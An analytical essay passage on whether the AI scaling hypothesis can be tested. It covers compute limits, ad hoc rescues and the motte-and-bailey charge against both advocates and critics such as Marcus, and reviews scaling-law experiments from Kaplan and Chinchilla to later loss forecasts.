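A claim that scaling will produce general AI by 2030 implies a limit on compute, because the amount needed can't exceed what developers are able to use by then. Epoch AI estimates this limit at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 2 × 10^30 at the top of its range for power. If a training run at the limit failed, an advocate could still say, perhaps correctly, that 10^35 FLOP would have worked, but the claim about 2030 would be false.

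A spending limit can also cap the compute budget. The Believer in Patel's debate says the world could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute before the cost reached 1% of global output. Using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that comes to the same 2 × 10^29 FLOP. An advocate who thinks nobody would ever pay more than this has a testable claim even without a date. One who thinks governments would pay ten times more should say so before the run, because raising the limit after each failure would make the claim impossible to refute.

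A budget stated in FLOP also leaves less room for argument than one stated in what researchers call effective compute, which combines actual compute with gains from better chips, algorithms and post-training. The Believer says that 1% of global output could probably buy a "GPT-8 level model", which he defines as one that performs like GPT-4 scaled up 100 million times. Only a factor of 10,000 comes from actual compute, and the other gains have to supply the rest. Effective compute is reasonable to forecast but very hard to audit. If the model disappoints, an advocate can say that the algorithms improved less than expected and that the effective compute never reached the target.

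Better methods can also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. A commenter in the thread specified that this covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, and guessed that recent improvements had made pretraining compute about three times as effective. backslashN found this alarming because proposals for international agreements on AI often rely on monitoring large amounts of compute.

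It also means that most models have stayed well below the ceiling. Each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have taken 10^27 FLOP if it had followed that pattern. But GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to market pressure, which left OpenAI little time to scale up its newer training methods. Some undisclosed runs may be larger. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Anthropic's Mythos used about 10^27 FLOP.

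Someone who named 10^29 FLOP can still fairly reply "not enough scale yet", but someone who said in 2020 that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would be enough no longer can, because training Grok 4 used more than that.

### When the reply is legitimate

The reply "not enough scale yet" is legitimate when its advocate names the scale at which the failure should disappear and accepts that a failure at that scale would count against the hypothesis. The advocate should also have a reason for choosing that scale other than wanting to save the hypothesis. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, solve 10%, 22% and 34% of a set of problems. An advocate who predicts that the next model will solve about 46% is extending a visible trend, and a score of 35% would be strong evidence against the claim. If all three models had scored 10%, the advocate would have no trend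 to extend and could only guess that more scale would help.

Epoch AI expects predictable gains on tasks where scaling has already brought progress, but says it is unclear how much more scaling general AI would take. Some scores fall and then recover as models grow, so a flat or falling score does not prove that scale is useless. But an advocate who expects a recovery should say at what scale it will begin.

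A stated rate of progress also helps to settle whether a model fell short at all. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4o and found that it scored about 20% higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 26% higher on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Across many models, tenfold more compute had recently brought gains of 14% and 19% on these tests, respectively. By that standard GPT-4.5 did about as well as it should have, so the reply "not enough scale yet" was not needed. Its users may have had good reasons to be disappointed, but they had not said how large a gain they expected.

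An advocate can legitimately raise the compute budget after a failure, since the first attempt may have shown how much is needed. But the revision still has to pass Lakatos's test. If the advocate raises the budget after every failure and never correctly predicts the next result, the revisions are ad hoc.

### One wait that paid off and one that did not

Neural networks for vision are the best example in favor of waiting for more scale. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, who recalled that Geoffrey Hinton had been trying the same thing for 30 years before it worked. The breakthrough was AlexNet, which a graduate student trained in 2012 on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. Norvig thought that computing power made the biggest difference, though he also credited a large new set of labelled images and some small changes to the algorithm.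 A critic in 2005 could have pointed out that Hinton's side had been asking for more time for two decades, but would have been wrong to conclude that the networks would never work.

Moravec at least said roughly when his prediction could be checked. He expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s. The computer scientist Jim Gray joked in 1999 that supercomputers ought to be nearing human intelligence already, and concluded that researchers were missing something fundamental. Branwen replies that nobody was using the supercomputers for this. Their owners kept them for work such as physics simulations, and would never have given one up for years of experiments on neural networks. The necessary compute may have existed in 1999, but a hypothesis about what compute can do has not failed until someone uses that compute to test it.

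In particle physics, supporters of supersymmetry have kept raising the scale at which they expect evidence. The theory predicts a heavier partner for every known particle. Many physicists expected CERN's LEP collider to find some of these partners in the 1990s, and when it did not, they looked to its more powerful successor, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC has found none either, and supporters have since proposed higher masses. The basic theory does not fix the masses, so no collider can rule it out. The failed searches did weaken a narrower claim, that the partners had to be fairly light to explain the mass of the Higgs boson. That claim put a rough upper limit on the masses, much as a compute budget limits scale, and it has lost a great deal of support.

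It is hard to show that AI researchers have raised the required amount of compute in this way, because so few of them named an amount. In December 2020 Branwen still found hardly anyone willing to predict on the record what larger models would do. The switch from compute used in training to compute used in answering, which Marcus calls a shell game, can hide a failure just as well as raising the required amount can, and it needs the same remedy.

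### "That was not real understanding"

Critics have a matching reply, which is to deny that a success was genuine. They need it to keep the claim that no amount of compute is enough, since a single genuine success would refute that claim. In 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, announced that AI was now all about scale and that the game was over. Marcus, in *What game over for the latest paradigm*, conceded that bigger and bigger models had so far done more and more impressive things, but disputed what years of rising scores on some measures could show.

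He had a point, because a score can rise for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Patel's Skeptic shows how to make the objection properly. He picks questions at random from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and one asks who was president when Bill Clinton was born, which a model could answer from memory. He also mentions a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not say who her son was. Each objection identifies what is missing, so it can be tested. If a later model answers fresh questions that it could not have memorised, or identifies the son from his mother's name, the critic has to accept the result.

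The objection is ad hoc when the critic chooses the standard after seeing the success. Suppose a critic has said for years that a certain task requires understanding, and a model then performs it. The critic is free to decide that the task never required understanding, but must then concede that the earlier argument was wrong and name another task that does. Saying that the model is "just" multiplying numbers does not identify such a task. Branwen replies that any success in AI would have to look like this, since a working program must consist of steps that are not themselves intelligent.

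Patel applies the standard to GPT-4. He says one could explain its performance by a huge lookup table that will never generalise, but none of the sceptics had "pre-registered" that explanation. If they had, they could also have said which questions a lookup table would get wrong.

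## The charge that advocates switch between a bold claim and a modest one

Some people answer an objection by replacing the disputed claim with one that is easier to defend, which the replies "not enough scale yet" and "that was not real understanding" don't do. Suppose an advocate says that scaling will produce general AI. If a critic objects and the advocate answers that larger models keep getting better, the answer may be true, but the critic hadn't denied it.

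### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle. People lived in the bailey, a pleasant stretch of land behind a ditch. When attackers pressed hard, the residents retreated to the motte, a mound with a dark, damp stone tower that was very hard to capture, and they came back once the attackers had given up. In a motte-and-bailey doctrine, the bailey is an exciting claim that is hard to defend, and the motte is a dull one that is easy to defend.

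Shackel was writing about postmodernists. The physicist Alan Sokal had published a hoax paper that asserted, among other fashionable doctrines, that there is no external world independent of human beings. Stanley Fish, a literary scholar, replied that sociologists of science of course think the world is real, and that people construct only the vocabularies they use to describe it. Shackel calls this a retreat to a trivial truth.

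Shackel found another kind of retreat in Michel Foucault, who made dramatic statements about truth and power but also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced the word with this definition in Foucault's sentences, he was left with ordinary remarks about institutions. The same substitution works on "scaling" and "general AI".

In a later blog post, Shackel separated the doctrine from the bad arguments it makes possible. The doctrine is only a set of claims, some safe and some not. The basic fallacy, "Motte, therefore Bailey", is to offer evidence for the safe claim as if it supported the exciting one. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* connects the pattern with Popper's worry about theories that nothing can refute. A skilled pseudoscientist switches between versions of a theory and may accuse critics of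 misrepresenting it.

To make the charge fairly, a critic has to show that the same speaker or group made both claims on record and fell back on the modest one when challenged. The full pattern also includes a return to the bold claim, since someone who never goes back to it may simply have changed their mind. The charge doesn't apply when one researcher says that scale is enough and another, who disagrees, says only that loss keeps falling.

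Shackel allows an exception for people who declare their adherence to one doctrine. Critics can object if some of them advance the bold claim while others defend the modest one. This exception could apply to a company with an official position, but it is harder to apply to "advocates of scaling" in general. In 2020, Branwen described OpenAI and DeepMind as both wanting enormous networks but disagreeing about whether they would be enough.

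The blogger Scott Alexander did much to popularise the term "motte and bailey". One example in his Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) is close to this subject. Some people predict a "singularity" with certainty, defining it only as technology becoming unimaginably different, then use the word for a specific and much less certain story about machines that improve themselves. Alexander also describes the reverse tactic, the "weak man", in which a critic attacks a real but unrepresentative opponent. An advocate can accuse a critic of this for attacking "scale is all you need", a slogan sold on T-shirts, and the critic can reply that the advocate is retreating to a more modest claim. Alexander advises dropping the disputed word and stating the exact claim, so that any switch is obvious.

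### Marcus's shell game

In November 2024, Marcus complained that claims about "scaling" had gone from precise to vague. He said that people once used the word to mean they could predict a language model's performance almost exactly from the amount of data and compute. By late 2024, in his account, it covered longer training, more post-training and more time spent on each problem, and the promise was only "I think it will get better, not sure how much". He adds that the old promise could justify a very expensive bet, because a company knew what performance it would get for its billions.

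The vaguer claim is certainly weaker, but it is less clear that anyone made the exact claim in the form Marcus gives it. Kaplan and colleagues predicted loss, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and its pass rate on some programming problems. Marcus also says that the increases were supposed to be exponential, but under the formula for GPT-3, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 10%. The advocate he quotes is Altman, who did not say exactly how deep learning improves, or at what, when he described his "religious level belief". Nor did Altman say in the quoted remarks that scale is enough for general AI.

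Nadella's "new scaling law" fits the pattern even less well. Someone who retreats to a modest claim says they meant it all along, but Nadella called the law new. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) reports that in the same period Nadella also said that scaling laws are observations like Moore's law, not physical laws, and that some scepticism was good. Marcus had made the same comparison in 2022. He could fairly say that Nadella had come round to his view, but in that case Nadella wasn't pretending that his position had stayed the same.

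The same goes for Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known champion of scaling. After press reports that new models had disappointed their developers, he said that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that the field was back in an age of discovery. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, call such reversals flip-flopping and suggest a commercial motive, since Sutskever had to raise money for large models at OpenAI and now runs a start-up with far less capital than its rivals. They add that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 let companies save face by admitting to trouble with larger models while saying they were switching to a different kind of scaling.

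These are good reasons to distrust the forecasts of people who run AI companies. But someone who flip-flops gives up the bold claim instead of keeping it for later, as they would with a motte-and-bailey doctrine. Altman mocked Marcus for doubting deep learning, then later spoke of plateaus and admitted that nobody knew how GPT-5 would turn out. Marcus himself described that as a change in Altman's thinking.

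One of Amodei's forecasts comes closer to a retreat. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, he recalled saying eight or nine months earlier that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He said this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He called it a weak criterion and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He is entitled to reject that reading, because lines of code and jobs are very different things. But the forecast, as he recalled it, was not limited to "some places". *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) concludes that Amodei had been too aggressive about progress in coding, or at least about how fast it would spread.

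### Evidence for one claim offered for another

The charge is stronger when it concerns an inference from the modest claim to the bold one, because a critic doesn't have to show that anyone retreated. "AI scaling myths", a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, describes such an inference without using Shackel's term. Many people infer that scaling will continue towards general AI from the fact that the scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude. The laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word. Users care about what a model can do, and no comparable law predicts which abilities the next increase in scale will bring. Arguing from the scaling laws to general AI is "Motte, therefore Bailey" unless one also explains how lower loss leads to the abilities models still lack.

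Branwen tried to supply that step by arguing that the last fraction of a bit has to come from understanding. So the inference isn't always a fallacy, but it is one when someone points to a straight line on a graph of loss and leaves that step out.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accuse chief executives who had predicted "AGI in 3 years" of weakening their definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence) to avoid admitting a mistake. This would be Foucault's manoeuvre with a different word, and the charge would be serious because the same people would have made both claims. However, the essay does not name any executives or compare their earlier and later definitions. To support the accusation, a critic would need an early definition and a later, weaker one from the same person, and evidence that the person had presented them as the same.

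Their own claims also vary in strength. They say there is "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to general AI. Their main argument is that language models may only learn tasks represented in their training data, in which case more data would eventually stop helping. But they call the evidence for this incomplete, accept a wide range of reasonable readings, and say they "lean toward the skeptical view", which is too tentative to justify near certainty.

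### How advocates reply

One reply is that serious advocates never promised general AI from pretraining alone. Amodei has the best claim to this defence. He told Patel that the 2017 document setting out his hypothesis was not specifically about language models, and that people were also scaling up reinforcement learning at the time, for games such as Go and Dota. He was speaking from memory and his dates are slightly off, since he also said that GPT-1 had just come out, and it appeared in 2018. But *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* doubts that he was rewriting history. If his account is right, his hypothesis included reinforcement learning years before anyone needed it to defend the hypothesis.

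Amodei's document can't show that the charge is false of other advocates. Branwen's strong hypothesis held that nothing was needed beyond larger networks of a design that scales. De Freitas declared the game over in 2022. He listed making models safer and more efficient among the remaining work, but he plainly thought no fundamental discovery was missing.

A related reply is that new kinds of scaling are still scaling, and letting a model think for longer does use more compute. But the original idea was so striking because developers only had to make everything bigger. Narayanan and colleagues point out that there are many ways to use more compute when a model is answering, and which ones work depends on the problem. In one of their studies, a model wrote solutions to a coding task until a checking program accepted one. When the checker was slightly imperfect, performance in many realistic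 settings peaked at about ten attempts and then got worse. OpenAI's o1 made big gains on mathematics and physics exams, smaller ones in biology and almost none in English.

That evidence is from 2024 and concerns the first reasoning models. By February 2026 Amodei was telling Patel that Anthropic saw steady gains from reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks, with scores that were "log-linear" in training time. This means that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. If a model scores 40% after one unit of training and 50% after ten, it should score 60% after a hundred, and a score of 51% would count heavily against the claim. (The line has to bend eventually, because no score can exceed 100%.)

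Under Lakatos's rule, it is legitimate to extend "scaling" to reinforcement learning if the new version yields a prediction that the old one did not, and the prediction comes true. Outsiders need the scaling curve to make and test such predictions. Patel said in the same interview that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had published its graph of o1's mathematics scores without labels on the compute axis, so readers could see that scores rose with compute but couldn't use the graph to predict the next model's performance.

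The modest claim also used to seem bolder. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, remarks that people now regard it as almost trivial that a bigger model trained with more compute will be better. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei described the hypothesis as the claim that more compute and data, with fairly simple algorithms, improve AI at all kinds of cognitive tasks, and said he couldn't overemphasise how unlikely that had seemed in 2019 and 2020. Anyone who made that claim then was making a risky prediction and deserves credit for it, but that credit doesn't extend to the claim that scale is enough.

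### Would a new paradigm only let scaling continue?

In May 2026 Alexander offered a defence that does not rely on the sufficiency version. His Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses people who think general AI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He grants for the sake of argument that it needs one, but denies that it must therefore be far away.

His first argument is about waiting times. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017 and modern deep learning from about 2010. Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb, says that something which has lasted a given number of years will typically last about as many again. The median wait for an advance as big as the transformer would therefore be nine years, and for one as big as deep learning sixteen. In its usual form the rule is

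chance of waiting longer than t years = a / (a + t)

where a is the number of years since the last such advance. With a = 9, there is a 75% chance of waiting more than three years, so a 25% chance that the advance comes sooner, which is Alexander's figure. For deep learning he gives five years. He doesn't give the other end of the range. By the same formula, there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another transformer and more than 48 for another deep learning. Alexander considers these waits too long, because the number of researchers has grown so fast and AI will soon be helping them. That may be right, but then the growth in research is doing the work and not Lindy's Law.

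His second argument, which bears more directly on scaling, is that past paradigms allowed scaling to continue after an older method had stopped improving with more compute. He predicts that if language models stop improving too, there will be "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try proposals they already have, and then progress will resume where it stopped and at the same rate.

Many outcomes would fit Alexander's view. Extrapolation works if language models go all the way to general AI, and also if they stall and something else takes over. But a long stall would count against him. If a broad index of benchmarks grew at less than half its earlier rate for two years, while developers kept adding compute and trying new methods, his figure of a few months would be badly wrong. He doesn't say how large a slowdown would count as a wall, though, so a supporter could always say that the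 few months hadn't begun.

His own list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. He can answer, as Branwen did about the supercomputers of the 1990s, that researchers lacked the compute and that today's laboratories have plenty. Similarly, he says that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, which has now been done. This assumes that a successor to today's language models could use what has already been built. One reader of Astral Codex Ten raised an argument that reinforcement learning cannot turn a system trained to imitate into one that learns continually, because a continual learner has to be trained as one from the start. Such a system could use the existing data centres, but it might not be able to use the trained models, and it could start well behind the language models it was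 meant to replace.

Alexander is open about which claim he is defending, so he isn't retreating. Someone who quoted him to defend the sufficiency version would be retreating, because they would be replacing "known methods are enough" with "somebody will soon find the missing method". If the scaling hypothesis meant the second claim, almost any success would confirm it, including success by the kind of system Marcus has recommended for decades.

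### The mirror charge

Critics can switch claims too, and people in online discussions have used Shackel's term against both Marcus and his opponents. In Marcus's case, the bold claim is that progress from scaling will stall, and the modest one is that pure scaling has not produced general AI.

In *Deep Learning*, a critical survey from 2018, Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". In March 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than GPT-3, as one of his readers pointed out. In a post on X that was circulating in 2026, Marcus said that many people misremembered the essay. He wrote that he had argued in it that scaling language models alone would not lead to general AI and that developers would need symbolic tools (traditional explicit rules and programs). It was not, he said, about revenue or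 AI's "potential upper limits".

The 2022 text partly supports Marcus. In the two paragraphs he reprinted in 2025, he says that the measures that improved with scale had not captured "genuine comprehension", which is a point about what scale can achieve. He says only that the scaling laws might not hold forever. Later in 2022, his *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* discussed a paper by 442 researchers who had found progress with scale on some measures but not others. "The stuff that isn't scaling is the 'wall'," he wrote. So he had published a modest reading before GPT-4 appeared and did not invent it to explain GPT-4 away.

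But the test Shackel applied to Foucault's definition is awkward for Marcus. Substituting Marcus's own meaning of "wall" into his title gives the claim that deep learning is running into some things that do not improve with scale, which hardly anyone would have mocked or even noticed.

Marcus has also claimed credit for the bolder reading. In early 2025 he conceded that he had not foreseen in the essay how well OpenAI's Deep Research might work, but he called the essay "bang on" in most other respects, including "anticipating the slowing of pure LLMs". In a single sentence to Communications of the ACM, he said that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the essay and that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to general AI. These claims are compatible, since progress in language models could slow while progress in AI as a whole did not, but they need different evidence.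 An essay credited with both is very hard to refute, because a disappointing model supports the first claim and an impressive one does not refute the second.

Marcus meets the conditions for a fair charge of switching claims at least as well as anyone he accuses. Both claims are his and are on record, and he invoked the modest one when people mocked the essay. The record doesn't clearly show that he returned to the stronger claim afterwards.

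Marcus's target has narrowed. His 2022 title referred to "deep learning". In 2025, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* described the target as "pure pretraining scaling", and late that year *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* described it as the idea that scaling language models could achieve general intelligence. If the hypothesis is only about pretraining, Amodei can agree that it is false without conceding anything.

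The modest claim was true when Marcus made it in February 2025, but it did not specify a compute budget. He cited Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still invented an earthquake and mislabelled the parts of a bicycle. These errors are evidence only about that amount of compute and the methods used. He also cited the end of the Humane AI Pin, a wearable gadget, which is evidence about a product. By November 2026 his case had become largely financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) points to falling share prices and the cost of training, and admits that he got some things wrong, in particular how long the high valuations would last. He had been giving financial warnings since 2023, so this is not a retreat. However, a crash in AI shares would test the economics of scaling rather than what larger models can do.

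The word "pure" now needs defining. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines a language model with code interpreters and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model and gives it tools. Marcus counts such systems as hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, and in May 2026 he called the trend toward them "absolute vindication" (Marcus, 2026). In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he says that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while maintaining in public that scaling alone will work. An advocate of scaling can credit the same product to the compute that went into the model. If every future system uses tools, Marcus can say that none of them is pure scaling, and the claim that pure scaling fails will never be tested.

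Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing successively larger models, all trained by the same recipe, with the same harness and tools, then testing them again without tools. If scores rise with model size in the first test, the harness cannot explain the rise. If the larger models score no higher than the smaller ones without tools, even on tasks that do not obviously require tools, Marcus would have much better evidence than the fact that Claude Code contains an interpreter.

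## Training experiments: does loss follow the predicted curve?

Since 2020, researchers have tested the loss version by training successively larger models with the same recipe. It is the easiest version to test because loss is a single number that changes fairly smoothly with scale. These tests have overturned one well-known scaling law.

### How the test works

Researchers first fix a network design, a mixture of training text, and rules for adjusting the training settings as models grow. They then train a series of small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger model before training that model the same way. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* describes the usual set-up, in which the models belong to one family and differ only in their number of parameters and amount of training data.

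The test should allow a margin of error at least as large as chance variation. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point. But a wide margin makes the test too easy to pass, because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. Under the GPT-3 formula, almost two-thirds of a training run's compute could be wasted and the final loss would still be within 5% of the prediction.

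The size gap between the small models and the large one also matters. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how far a law stays accurate beyond the models used to fit it.

### The laws of 2020 and their predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss fell as parameters to the power −0.076, as training tokens to the power −0.095 and as compute to the power −0.050, provided nothing else was in short supply. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5%. They saw no sign of the trends bending at the largest scales they tested.

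Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their laws would have to fail. They advised developers to spend most new compute on larger models, so training data would grow only as compute to the power 0.26. Under the data law, the loss could then fall only as compute to the power −0.03, but the compute law predicted a faster fall, with a power of −0.050. They calculated that the two laws would contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute, and at a loss of about 1.7 nats. They conjectured that transformers would by then have extracted all the reliable information in text, and that the loss would level off. This was a risky prediction, although they warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

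### How Chinchilla overturned the allocation rule

A larger model takes more compute to train on each token, so developers with a fixed amount of compute have to choose between more parameters and more data. Kaplan and colleagues proposed that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. Many developers loosely followed this rule. For example, GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

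Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for several lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the runs:

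L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the second term is the loss due to too few parameters, and the third is the loss due to too little training. All three methods implied that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues over the best model size partly to the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each adjustment. Developers usually shrink it during training, and a model does best when the shrinking finishes at about the same time as the training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. When they read off the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still too high, so short training looked less effective than it was. The error was largest at the smallest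 compute budgets, where it made small models with relatively long training look best. This exaggerated how fast the best size grows with compute. Many of their models were also tiny, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

For a compute budget the size of Gopher's, Kaplan and colleagues' constants give a best model size of roughly 500 to 800 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gave 40 to 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimate by using the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and scored 67.6% on the MMLU benchmark against Gopher's 60.0%.

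The comparison has some weaknesses. Chinchilla was trained with a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokeniser, and with four times the data it was more likely to have seen some of the test text. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only two comparable models at that scale. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain the failure of a rule that recommended a model larger than Gopher.

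### An error in Chinchilla's own formula

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third method. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph. When they fitted the formula to 240 of these points, they got different constants:

L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The original fit put the exponent relating the best model size to compute between 0.454 and 0.455. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500. One of the lead authors later confirmed that the range was too narrow because they had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. They had also rounded another exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about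 13% for a typical dataset.

The correction strengthened the main finding. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with the ratio they used for Chinchilla.

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Tenfold compute means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens |
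| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times each |
| Second method | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 and 3.2 times |
| Third method, as published | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 and 3.5 times |
| Third method, corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.49 | 3.3 and 3.1 times |

The corrected formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. It predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher, of which 0.05 comes from having too few parameters and 0.13 from having too little data. For Chinchilla, it predicts a loss of about 1.97, with roughly 0.08 from each. The change in the floor, from 1.69 to 1.82, matters more for the scaling hypothesis. A model like Chinchilla is 0.16 nats above the floor under the corrected formula, compared with 0.23 under the published one, so the published formula overestimates the remaining room for improvement by nearly half.

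### Two forecasts of a larger model's loss

Chinchilla tested a prediction about which of two models would be better. OpenAI tested the curve itself by forecasting GPT-4's loss, extrapolating much further and using no partial results from the run. The forecast succeeded, but OpenAI's report gives no error figure. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because the report's graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and the test text was private.

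Marin, a team that releases its models publicly, later ran an open test. According to its *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team recorded a forecast of the final loss for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. The forecast was based on small models that used at most a 300th of the larger run's compute, and it was within 0.2% of the actual loss. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that a 300-fold increase in compute to that scale lowers the loss by about 16%, so the error was roughly an eightieth of the expected improvement. Marin also released models trained from several random starting points, so others can compare the error with chance variation.

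This is the better-documented success, but the model was small by current standards. Its training took 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute and 1/5,000 of Grok 4's.

### Did the general claim deserve to survive?

Hoffmann and colleagues refuted Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, but the general claim that loss falls predictably survived. Their new curve correctly predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size would beat it with the same training compute, whereas the old rule implied the opposite. If the new curve had only fit the old results, a critic could fairly object that the general claim will always survive, because researchers can discard any curve that fails and fit another.

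Porian and colleagues tested the explanation for the failure separately in 2024. They reproduced both the 2020 and the 2022 results by changing the learning-rate schedule, the way they counted parameters and a few training settings, as Li and colleagues recount. This resembles the discovery of Neptune more than the search for Vulcan, because the test supported the explanation. The new rule also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues found in their own laws. If data grows as the square root of compute, the data law allows the loss to fall as compute to the power −0.048, almost the same as the −0.050 in the compute law.

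So the claim survives in a narrower form: if developers keep to one recipe, divide compute sensibly and have enough fresh text, a curve fitted to small models will forecast the loss of a larger one. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. The forecasts for GPT-4 and Marin's model support the narrower claim over the increases in compute they covered, but they can't show that the same curve holds for another recipe or another thousandfold increase.

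### How flexible fitting weakens the test

The more adjustable constants a formula has, the less a good fit counts for. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows the curve to change slope. With one such break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the scale and y is the loss or another measure of performance. The constants a, b and c₀ describe an ordinary power law with a floor. The break occurs around scale d, c₁ is the change in slope, and f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three constants. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve.

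For that reason they judged it by how well it predicted results it had not been fitted to. It gave the best extrapolations on 75% of the language tasks and 69% of the image tasks, while the next best formula led on 10% and 14%. They also suggest setting aside the largest of the small models and choosing the number of breaks that best predicts their results. Otherwise, researchers could add a break whenever a large model missed its forecast, and no result could refute the loss version.

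Results from small models may give no warning of a sharp break in the curve at a much larger scale. Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers and found that its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only when their data extended to at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data up to 415. The loss curves of language models have been far smoother than this, but that doesn't rule out a later break.

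The choice of data points can also determine the answer. Li and colleagues fitted laws using only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and the estimated best ratio was below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP. It was above 22 when they used only models with at least 22. Researchers who tested only one side of the best ratio would thus have found support for their own assumption. Dropping the largest models also shifted the estimate. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers see a similar effect in mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining. Removing the largest of the small runs makes the forecasts worse, and removing more makes the fit collapse.

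Even with the formula and data fixed, there may be no single best curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs using the usual procedure. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well and compared the extrapolations at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 on one dataset and 146 on another.

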